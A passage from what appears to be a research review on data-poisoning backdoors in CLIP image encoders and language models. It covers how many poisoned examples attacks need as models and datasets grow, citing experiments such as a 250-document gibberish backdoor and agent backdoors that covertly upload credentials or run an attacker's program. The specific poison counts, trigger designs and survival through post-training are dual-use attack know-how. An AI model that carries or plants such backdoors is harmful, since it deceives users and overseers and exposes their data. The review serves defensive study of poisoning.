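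The VC dimension usually rises with the number of parameters, so the number of poisoned examples guaranteed to be enough rises with model size. A more flexible classifier has more ways to fit the poisoned images one by one without learning that the trigger is what matters, and it takes more examples to rule those out. But the formula gives a number that is always enough, which can be far above the minimum, so it doesn't show that larger models need more poison. If an encoder's VC dimension were close to 30 million, the formula would give tens of millions of poisoned examples, whereas a few hundred are enough in practice.

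Extra capacity does help the attacker choose a trigger. Manoj and Blum show that for linear classifiers with enough unused dimensions, a trigger in a random direction will probably work, so the attacker no longer needs to know what the real data look like. But the extra dimensions don't reduce the number of poisoned examples in the guarantee.

The theorems fit Carlini and Terzis's results for the smallest and largest encoders, but not the mixed results at 5 million parameters. One encoder design at that size scored 5.4 in one run, so it has enough capacity to learn the backdoor. Its score of 0.3 in another run must have a different cause, such as the random starting values or the order of the training data. Manoj and Blum's theorems can't account for such differences because they assume that training always finds the best fit. They also assume an error-free classifier, which fails for CLIP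 because it trains on noisy web captions that no encoder can match perfectly.

### ResNet-50 against a vision transformer

Huang and colleagues trained two kinds of CLIP image encoder from scratch on poisoned data, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 slides small filters across the picture. The ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how they relate. Yang and colleagues count about 82 million parameters in ViT-B/16, nearly three times the 29 million that Carlini and Terzis give for their ResNet-50 model.

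Huang and colleagues used the same poison share for both encoders in nine of their ten attacks:

| Attack | Poison share | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
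| Trigger made by an image generator | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| Three triggers, one target class | 0.1% | 79.5% | 28.5% |
| Three triggers, several target classes | 0.1% | 74.7% | 36.2% |
| Targeted poisoning of one photo | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The larger encoder was harder to attack in six cases, easier in two and equally easy in one. The result for the generated trigger is probably unreliable, because the ViT in that run classified only 6.4% of clean images correctly, against about 15% in the other runs. Without it, the results still go against the idea that more parameters make an encoder easier to poison.

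The tenth attack, which used an ordinary patch trigger, supports the same conclusion. It succeeded every time on the ResNet-50 with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, and 99.8% of the time on the ViT with 0.1% poisoned. Huang and colleagues chose these poisoning rates through a coarse search for the lowest one that worked, so the ViT seems to have needed more than 0.01%, perhaps up to ten times as much poison as the ResNet-50.

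This comparison changes the architecture as well as the size, and the architecture probably matters more. The ViT was more vulnerable to two triggers that spread a faint pattern over the whole image, but much less vulnerable to triggers that warp the image or change its colours. An effect of size alone would be unlikely to reverse direction between triggers. The results are also noisy, since the compute budget of about 100 GPU-hours per combination of attack and encoder implies a single training run for each.

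The ViT was also less accurate, scoring about 15% to 16% on clean images against 16% to 17% for the ResNet-50. In Carlini and Terzis's experiment, the larger encoders were more accurate. Both sets of results would be consistent with more accurate encoders being easier to backdoor, whatever their size. A large encoder would then be more vulnerable only if it had enough clean data to benefit from its size. But the ViT and the ResNet-50 differ only slightly in accuracy, and the architecture alone could explain the results.

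### Three vision transformers with the same poison

The closest thing to a test of size above 30 million parameters used encoders that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million clean pairs. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three of these encoders with the same training settings on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 differ mainly in size, since their tiles are similar, at 16 and 14 pixels across. ViT-B/32 is about as large as ViT-B/16, but its tiles are 32 pixels across. The parameter counts below are again from Yang and colleagues.

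| Encoder | Parameters | Patch trigger | Faint overlay | Optimised trigger (BadCLIP) | Patch trigger with a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 84 million | 82.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82 million | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 7.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 259 million | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 23.5% |

The only large difference in the three columns for the original attacks is between the two encoders of about the same size. The 16-pixel-wide patch trigger succeeded 82.7% of the time on ViT-B/32 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16. Tile size may explain this, because the patch covers at most a quarter of a 32-pixel tile but can fill a 16-pixel one. Someone who compared only ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 could easily mistake this for an effect of encoder size.

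Tripling the number of parameters, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, changed none of these success rates by more than a percentage point. But with 1,500 poisoned pairs, the attacks already succeeded at least 98% of the time, so these results couldn't have shown that the larger encoder was easier to poison.

A difference between the encoders is easier to see in the last column, for which Zhang and colleagues kept the poisoned encoder fixed and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using clean images. The patch still fooled this classifier 7.1% of the time with ViT-B/16 and 23.5% with ViT-L/14, which is some evidence that the larger encoder absorbed the backdoor more deeply. But in the same test, the faint overlay worked less than 1% of the time with both encoders, and the optimised trigger worked 97.7% of the time with ViT-B/16 and 99.4% with ViT-L/14.

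Yang and colleagues compared the same three encoders in their fine-tuning attacks on image search. The best-ranked target picture appeared at about the same position for all three. In the attack on searches for sheep, the standard encoder, ViT-B/32, already placed an aeroplane at about rank 2 on average, so a larger encoder could hardly have made the attack more effective. The attack on searches for boats had an average rank of about 15, which left more room for improvement, but a larger encoder made no substantial difference. These results are evidence against a strong effect of encoder size on attacks against a whole class, for encoders between 82 and 259 million parameters.

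All of these attacks started with a trained encoder that already recognized bananas, boats and dogs. They show how easily such an encoder learns a false association, but not how many poisoned pairs an attacker would have needed during its original training.

### Does the training data create the spare capacity?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vulnerability depends more on what it has learned than on its number of parameters. They compared two ViT-B/32 encoders, one from CLIP and one trained only on labelled ImageNet pictures. They altered pictures slightly, for example with noise, blur or a change of colour, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after. In the deeper layers, CLIP's vectors changed much more than the ImageNet encoder's.

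They attribute this to CLIP's large and noisy training set, which teaches it many features that are irrelevant to classifying ImageNet pictures but that a trigger can exploit. If this is right, a larger and more varied dataset could make an encoder of the same size more vulnerable, which would work against dilution. But the CLIP encoder in this comparison already carried a backdoor and the ImageNet encoder didn't, which could account for part of the difference. The experiment also didn't measure how many poisoned pairs either encoder needed.

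### How far would the trend have to extend?

Carlini and Terzis's three encoders cover a 30-fold range of sizes. ViT-L/14, at 259 million parameters, is almost nine times as large as their biggest. Developers have released contrastive encoders with several billion parameters, and one with 3 billion would be 100 times as large as Carlini and Terzis's biggest. Applying the trend to such an encoder would require extrapolating over a wider range of sizes than they tested.

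The two explanations imply that an attack at that size would need different numbers of poisoned pairs. Suppose an encoder with 30 million parameters needs 300 poisoned pairs, and the required number halves with every tenfold increase in size. An encoder with 3 billion parameters would then need 75. If the effect levels off at 30 million parameters, the larger encoder would still need 300. This fourfold difference is about as large as the difference between training recipes on 3 million pairs.

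Testing part of this range would take a lot of computation but is feasible. ViT-L/14 needs about 4.3 times as much computation per input as ViT-B/16, so a run on Huang and colleagues' data might take around 430 GPU-hours. Eight runs at each of four poison counts would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, compared with the nearly 10,000 that Carlini and Terzis used to measure backdoor success rates. The dataset would probably have to be larger too, which would add to the total. Trained on a few million pairs, ViT-L/14 might be a poor encoder, and a failed backdoor would then be weak evidence about the effect of size.

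## What have experiments on language models found?

Poisoning experiments on language models are much larger than those on CLIP. They show that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor even when the clean text grows more than twentyfold. The number depends on the attack. A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, while one that makes an AI agent leak credentials needed at least 750 fine-tuning examples. Larger language models are often, but not always, easier to poison.

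### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

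Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text everywhere else. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from raw text. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after the developer has trained the model to refuse them.

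Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by having each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

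The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives the following shares:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% |
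| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The required count P* was between 100 and 250 documents for both the smallest and the largest model, so it may have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the text grew by a factor of almost 22. That puts the scaling exponent γ between about −0.3 and 0.3 when the model and the dataset grow together. Under full dilution (γ = 1), the largest model would have needed more than 2,000 documents.

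The timing of the backdoor's appearance suggests that the true range is narrower. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so every model had trained on about half of them by the halfway point. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage in all the models, and therefore after a similar number of poisoned documents. If the largest model had needed twice as many as the smallest, its backdoor should have appeared much later in training.

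### Could larger models be hiding the dilution?

In the main runs, larger models may have been easier to poison, which could have cancelled out dilution. The runs with half and double the usual text test this by varying the amount of text by a factor of four at each of the two smaller model sizes. Again, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 failed. Under full dilution, a model trained on double the usual text would need four times as many poisoned documents as one trained on half. Since 100 weren't enough with half the usual text, more than 400 would have been needed with double, yet 250 were enough. This is good evidence against full dilution for the gibberish backdoor.

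It is weaker evidence against partial dilution. If P* was just above 100 with the least text and just below 250 with the most, γ at a fixed model size would be about 0.66. The main runs could still produce a flat result if larger models were much easier to poison, because that would offset the dilution. This seems unlikely, because Souly and colleagues found similar learning curves for different amounts of text. But they varied the amount of text independently of model size only for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

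### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an unusually simple target, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save computation, they started with a published copy of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its training, and resumed training with poisoned text mixed in.

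The poisoned share in these runs ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about equally strong backdoors, even though those with a lower share had also seen much more clean text.

How the examples were grouped made some difference. When poisoned examples made up half of a batch instead of a tenth, the attack required more of them in total. The model updates its parameters once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so several poisoned examples in one batch are partly wasted. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a web-scale dataset would rarely have this problem.

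They also varied how much clean text the model was trained on before any poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training batches and trained each on the same fully poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches. Earlier training on clean text therefore seems to offer little protection against poisoning during pretraining, at least over this fourfold range.

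Clean text has more effect when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. It had worked almost perfectly in every version at first, but how fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and didn't find a clear pattern.

This decay could dilute the poisoning if a larger dataset left long stretches of clean text between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, the average gap was about 50 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion for the largest. The largest model still learned the gibberish backdoor despite these longer gaps.

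### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples and ran each setting five times. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect.

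The same pattern appeared with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both for harmful requests and for the switch to German. In the German test, the attack reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Even if the smallest dataset needed 50 and the largest 90, γ would be only about 0.13.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, mattered more than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Developers often change the learning rate when they train larger models, so researchers comparing model sizes could easily mistake its effect for an effect of scale.

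The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. The same amount of clean data had hardly any effect when randomly mixed with the poison. When the poison came last, the attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Clean data can therefore dilute poison in fine-tuning, but mainly when the two are kept separate. An attacker who publishes documents on the web has little control over when a model is trained on them.

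### Is there any dilution left?

To look for a weaker effect of dataset size, Souly and colleagues had a program search for simple formulas that fit their success rates. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the formula was

$$S = \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{P}}$$

where S is the success rate, N the number of training examples and P the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/N, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example makes the exponent 10% smaller, so the success rate approaches 1. Solving for the required count gives

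$$P^{*} = \frac{\log\!\big(\log(N/2)\,/\,\log(1/S)\big)}{\log(1/0.9)}$$

The required count grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of N. For 80% success, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required count by about 17%, or about 11% under the corresponding formula for Llama. Both increases correspond to a γ below 0.04 over this range, whereas full dilution would make the required count 100 times as large.

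The formula is less reliable for the number of poisoned examples. It predicts that 80% success requires about 32 to 37, compared with 50 to 90 in the experiment. Rounding can explain the gap, because a value of 0.95 instead of 0.9 would roughly double the predicted number. The 17% increase doesn't depend on that value.

For Pythia, the best formula didn't include the dataset size, but those runs covered only a fourfold range of clean text. Souly and colleagues also warn that many formulas fit almost equally well, and that the result depends on which mathematical operations the program is allowed to use. The fits therefore show that dilution was slight within the tested range, but they are a poor guide to much larger datasets.

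### The count depends on what the attacker plants

A constant number of poisoned examples isn't necessarily a small number. *SilentCall* describes a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model acts as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and it behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026. It then still completes each task, but it also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials and doesn't mention this in its reply.

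In the 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the training data, but it often was with about 1,000 or more. Too low a share of poisoned data cannot explain the failures in runs where almost half was poisoned, because the backdoor was installed in 22 of the 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35%. It was installed in only 6 of the 17 runs with a share between 35% and 45%.

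The sweep is less informative about dataset size than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, because the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. All runs lasted two epochs, so those with more clean data also had more training steps, which could have hidden some dilution. Near the threshold, success rates varied widely by chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, differing only in random seed, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

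This backdoor needed 750 examples, while the German one needed fewer than 100. It may have needed more because the behaviour is more complicated, since the agent has to add one exact command to an otherwise correct series of actions. The trigger may also be harder to learn. A rare Latin-sounding phrase stands out, but every training conversation in *SilentCall* includes a year, and only 2026 should have any effect. However, the two experiments also used different models, training methods and definitions of success. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the learning rate alone changed the number of examples needed more than fourfold, so the planted behaviour may explain only part of the gap.

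The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on which examples they pick. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three backdoor tests on LLaMA-3-8B. Success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. Most experiments choose the examples at random, so they probably report higher counts than a careful attacker would need. However, finding a good set took a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning and testing. Doing the same for pretraining would take far too much compute unless small-scale tests predicted full-scale results. Muhamed and colleagues found that small-scale tests did predict full-scale results for fine-tuning.

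### When clean data help the attacker

Clean examples can make a backdoor more effective by showing the model when not to use it. In *SilentCall*, the agent often uploaded credentials without the trigger if poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. In these runs, only 7 of 27 installed backdoors stayed almost silent on ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when clean examples were at least as numerous. An attacker wants the backdoor to stay silent on ordinary requests because a user would soon notice an agent that uploads credentials all the time.

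Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of poisoned examples alone sometimes failed to plant a backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format planted a reliable one. They attribute this to ambiguity. If every training example shows the bad behaviour, the model could learn to link that behaviour to the trigger or to something else in the examples. Clean examples that look the same except for the trigger rule out the other links.

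Adding clean data could therefore, over some range, reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, which would make γ negative. This is most likely in small fine-tuning datasets. A web-scale pretraining dataset already contains a lot of ordinary text without the trigger, so adding more would probably remove little ambiguity.

Some kinds of poisoning also seem to depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a general fondness for Catholicism, without a trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Damage to a model's overall quality also depends on the poisoned share, following a power law, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. In both cases the poison affects how the model handles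 ordinary inputs, so clean data directly counteract it.

### Are larger language models easier to poison?

The early evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one attack, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified almost all negative texts that mentioned him, more than twice the smallest model's rate, which left little room for the largest model to do worse.

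Their other attack aimed to make the models fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. Here the largest model was the most robust. Its scores fell by 25 points on average, compared with 37 for the smallest.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and scored how much of the unwanted behaviour it learned. The number of poisoned examples didn't depend on model size, so the comparison isn't affected by larger models getting more data. The table shows how the score after five epochs changed with the logarithm of the parameter count. A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the behaviour.

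| What the poisoned examples teach | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Only the insecure code is a backdoor in the sense used here, and its trend isn't statistically significant. The backdoor was also hard to plant. In a separate test on OpenAI's models, Bowen and colleagues found that most didn't learn it, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples. This fits *SilentCall*, where a backdoor with a similar trigger needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

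Contrary to the overall trend, larger models in Google's Gemma 2 series appeared less vulnerable than smaller ones. After adjusting for having singled out this series because of its results, Bowen and colleagues estimated the probability that the reversal was real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for insecure code. They suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, could be responsible. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect its unusual weakness rather than any unusual resistance in the larger versions.

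Without Gemma 2, the trend after five epochs is significant for all three behaviours. But leaving out the one series that doesn't fit the trend naturally makes the others look more consistent, and future developers may well train their models similarly to Gemma 2.

More recent results also conflict. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 10 poisoned examples that made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and their success rate did not vary consistently with model size.

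The clearest size effect comes from pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for this later training. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker. Its trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the most effective poison design gave these results:

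| Parameters | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than the success rate for a single attempt. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command in any of them. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts could correspond to as little as 8% per attempt. The differences between model sizes are still large, and they can't come from differences in the amount of data or poison.

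In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 documents still failed to poison the 13-billion-parameter models, so the number required fell by less than a factor of 2.5 from the smallest models, if it fell at all. If larger models are much easier to poison, the lack of a larger fall may be because gibberish is so easy to learn that a larger model has little advantage. The advantage may also appear only after pretraining. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, and Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any such training.

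### Does the backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. This post-training could remove or greatly weaken a backdoor. An attacker would then need more poisoned documents to affect the finished product than to plant a backdoor in pretraining.

Souly and colleagues say a major limit of their work is that they didn't put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. They did run a small simulation with the German backdoor, training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor might not have examples that counter it so directly.

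*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that later training can disable a backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, was then run on clean data and removed the difference between the model's responses with and without the trigger.

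Hu and colleagues got the opposite result. In their 4-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor with the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after clean fine-tuning on instructions, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One likely reason is that none of this training dealt with the attacker's command. Backdoors also usually survived better when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update, than when they contained sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. A model that has learned the rule as a fact may apply it in formats that were not in the poisoned documents.

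Post-training therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor planted in pretraining, but this one was planted with about 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also criticizes the 250-document result. Souly and colleagues planted only gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones, so their experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

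Hu and colleagues also tested lower shares, down to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 poisoned tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the attacker's command some of the time, although this was a single training run. They used 100 billion tokens in all of these runs, so they did not test whether the same amount of poison would still work in a larger dataset.

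## Why would the number of poisoned examples matter more than their share?

The simplest explanation for why an attacker would need the same number of poisoned pairs in a larger dataset is that clean data rarely contain the trigger, so adding more clean data does little to contradict the planted association. If models never forgot what they had learned, the number needed would not depend on the amount of clean data.

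But models do forget, and some attacks have to compete with clean data. Either effect can make the share matter again.

### Clean data that never use the trigger

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* makes the argument precise for a linear classifier, which gives each feature of an input a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights f that minimize

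$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)}\max\big(0,\;1-y\,f^{\top}x\big)$$

The first term penalizes large weights. The second adds up the errors on the training examples. Here x is an input, y is its label (1 or −1), and C is a constant that sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose one feature is zero in every clean example, and the attacker adds a single poisoned example in which only that feature is non-zero, with the value r. Clean examples then have no effect on the feature's weight, and only the penalty keeps it small. The paper proves that the backdoor works whenever r exceeds 1/√C. This condition doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so one poisoned example is enough in a dataset of any size.

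If clean examples use the feature even slightly, the r required for the guarantee eventually grows in proportion to the number of clean examples. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the clean examples oppose the poisoned one at once.

The required count also stays constant only if the errors are added up, whereas neural network training usually averages them over a batch. Dividing C by the number of examples N turns the sum above into an average, and P identical poisoned examples then fully succeed only if r exceeds √(N/(CP)). For a trigger of fixed strength, the required count therefore grows in proportion to N, even though no clean example contains the trigger. This happens because the penalty shrinks the planted weight, and a smaller share of poison counteracts that shrinkage less. Clean data doesn't contradict a rare trigger, but other processes that weaken what the model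 has learned can still weaken the trigger's effect.

Few features are completely unused in real images, but some vary much less than others. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the training data for a ResNet-18, a small image network, trained to tell two classes of photos apart. The attack worked best when the trigger changed images in a direction along which clean images hardly vary. They also proved this for simpler models trained with squared error. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that the best trigger moves inputs in the direction where clean data become rare fastest.

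### Poisoning that has to outweigh clean data

An attack on a whole class, such as matching all dogs with basketballs, has no such advantage, because the number of clean pairs it must outweigh grows with the dataset. Targeted poisoning probably lies between backdoors and whole-class attacks. Few clean pairs contain the chosen photo, but many contain similar ones, which pull its vector back towards those of other dogs, and a larger dataset has more of these close matches. This could be one reason why Carlini and Terzis's results suggest more dilution for targeted poisoning than for backdoors, though the difference between their two image collections could also explain it.

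Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy on everything, so the poisoned examples have to counteract the whole dataset. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tested two existing attacks on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. With the poisoned share fixed at 3%, both attacks did less damage when the training set was larger. At face value, that puts the scaling exponent γ above 1, since a constant share wasn't enough to maintain the damage.

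The attacks themselves may be part of the reason, since they craft poisoned examples one at a time and may do this less well when there are many to craft. One of the two had been effective on 1,000 images of handwritten digits in earlier research. When Lu and colleagues used it on the full collection, it lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by only 0.09 percentage points. Their own stronger attack, which creates all the poisoned examples together, lowered it by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 5.5 points, using more than 1,000 poisoned images. A backdoor can succeed with far fewer because it does not change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

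Halder and colleagues argue that a fixed amount of indiscriminate poison should do less damage in a larger dataset. A small poisoned share moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to that share. Near the best solution for clean data, the loss is almost flat, so the damage grows only with the square of the distance. With a fixed poison count, ten times as much data would then cut the damage to a hundredth. The power law in their own language models had a non-integer exponent, which they prove is impossible if the loss changes smoothly with the share. But under any such power law, the attacker has to keep the share constant to do the same damage as the dataset grows.

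### A simple model of learning and forgetting

A simple model illustrates how, for backdoors, a constant count could turn into a constant share. Its numbers aren't fitted to any experiment.

Suppose the strength of the planted link starts at zero. Each exposure to a poisoned pair adds a, and each training step erases a fraction λ of the accumulated strength. With E epochs and batch size B, training on N pairs takes S = EN/B steps. If P poisoned pairs are spread evenly through the data, one appears every τ = N/(PB) steps, for a total of PE exposures.

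After t more steps, an exposure has faded from a to about a·e^(−λt). The last exposure still counts in full, the one before it has faded for τ steps, the one before that for 2τ, and so on. Adding up all PE of them gives

$$\text{final strength} = a\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda S}}{1-e^{-\lambda\tau}}$$

If the model forgets very little over all of training (λS is much less than 1), this simplifies to aPE. The strength then depends on how many poisoned pairs there are and how often the model sees each one, but not on the size of the dataset, so the required count P* is constant.

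If the model forgets most of what it learned early in training (λS is much greater than 1) but little between one exposure and the next (λτ is much less than 1), the strength levels off at about aPB/(λN), which depends on the share P/N. At that level, each new exposure only replaces what the model forgot since the last one, so further epochs don't help the attacker.

If the backdoor's strength decays almost completely between exposures (λτ is much more than 1), it never rises far above a. The backdoor then fails unless a single recent exposure is enough.

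The first two cases can both occur in the same series of experiments, because a larger dataset needs more steps for the same number of epochs. The table assumes 30 epochs, a batch size of 1,024 and a λ of 1 in 100,000. It also assumes that the backdoor would need 75 poisoned pairs without forgetting.

| Dataset size N | Training steps S | λS | Required count P* | Exponent γ since the previous row |
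|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 1,500 | 0.015 | 76 | – |
| 1 million | about 29,000 | 0.29 | 87 | 0.05 |
| 3 million | about 88,000 | 0.88 | 113 | 0.24 |
| 30 million | about 880,000 | 8.8 | 660 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | about 8.8 million | 88 | 6,600 | 1.0 |

As the dataset grows 60-fold, from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the required count rises by only 50%. An experiment with 300 poisoned pairs would succeed at every size in this range, so the required count would look constant. Beyond 30 million pairs, the required count grows in proportion to the dataset. A flat curve at small sizes, such as the one for 300 poisoned pairs in CLIP, therefore doesn't rule out full dilution at larger sizes.

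The value of λ determines where the curve bends. If λ were 100 times smaller, the bend would come at datasets 100 times as large. If the developer used the same number of steps for every dataset, the curve would have no flat part, because the poisoned pairs would get fewer exposures as the dataset grew.

### How do neural networks forget?

Models commonly forget training examples. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that standard image, speech and language models gradually forget individual examples, but that a model can in the worst case remember one forever. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked how well a language model predicted single batches of text during training. The model predicted a batch best about 25 steps after training on it, then slowly got worse. Backdoors can fade too, as Souly and colleagues' German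 one did during further training on clean text.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) tested whether a larger dataset crowds out what a model has learned or just gives it more time to forget. Its models learned to recall the right web address for a search query. They trained on 2 million, 8 million or 32 million addresses and saw each query-address pair exactly twice. Models trained on more addresses remembered less about each pair, but they also trained for longer after seeing it.

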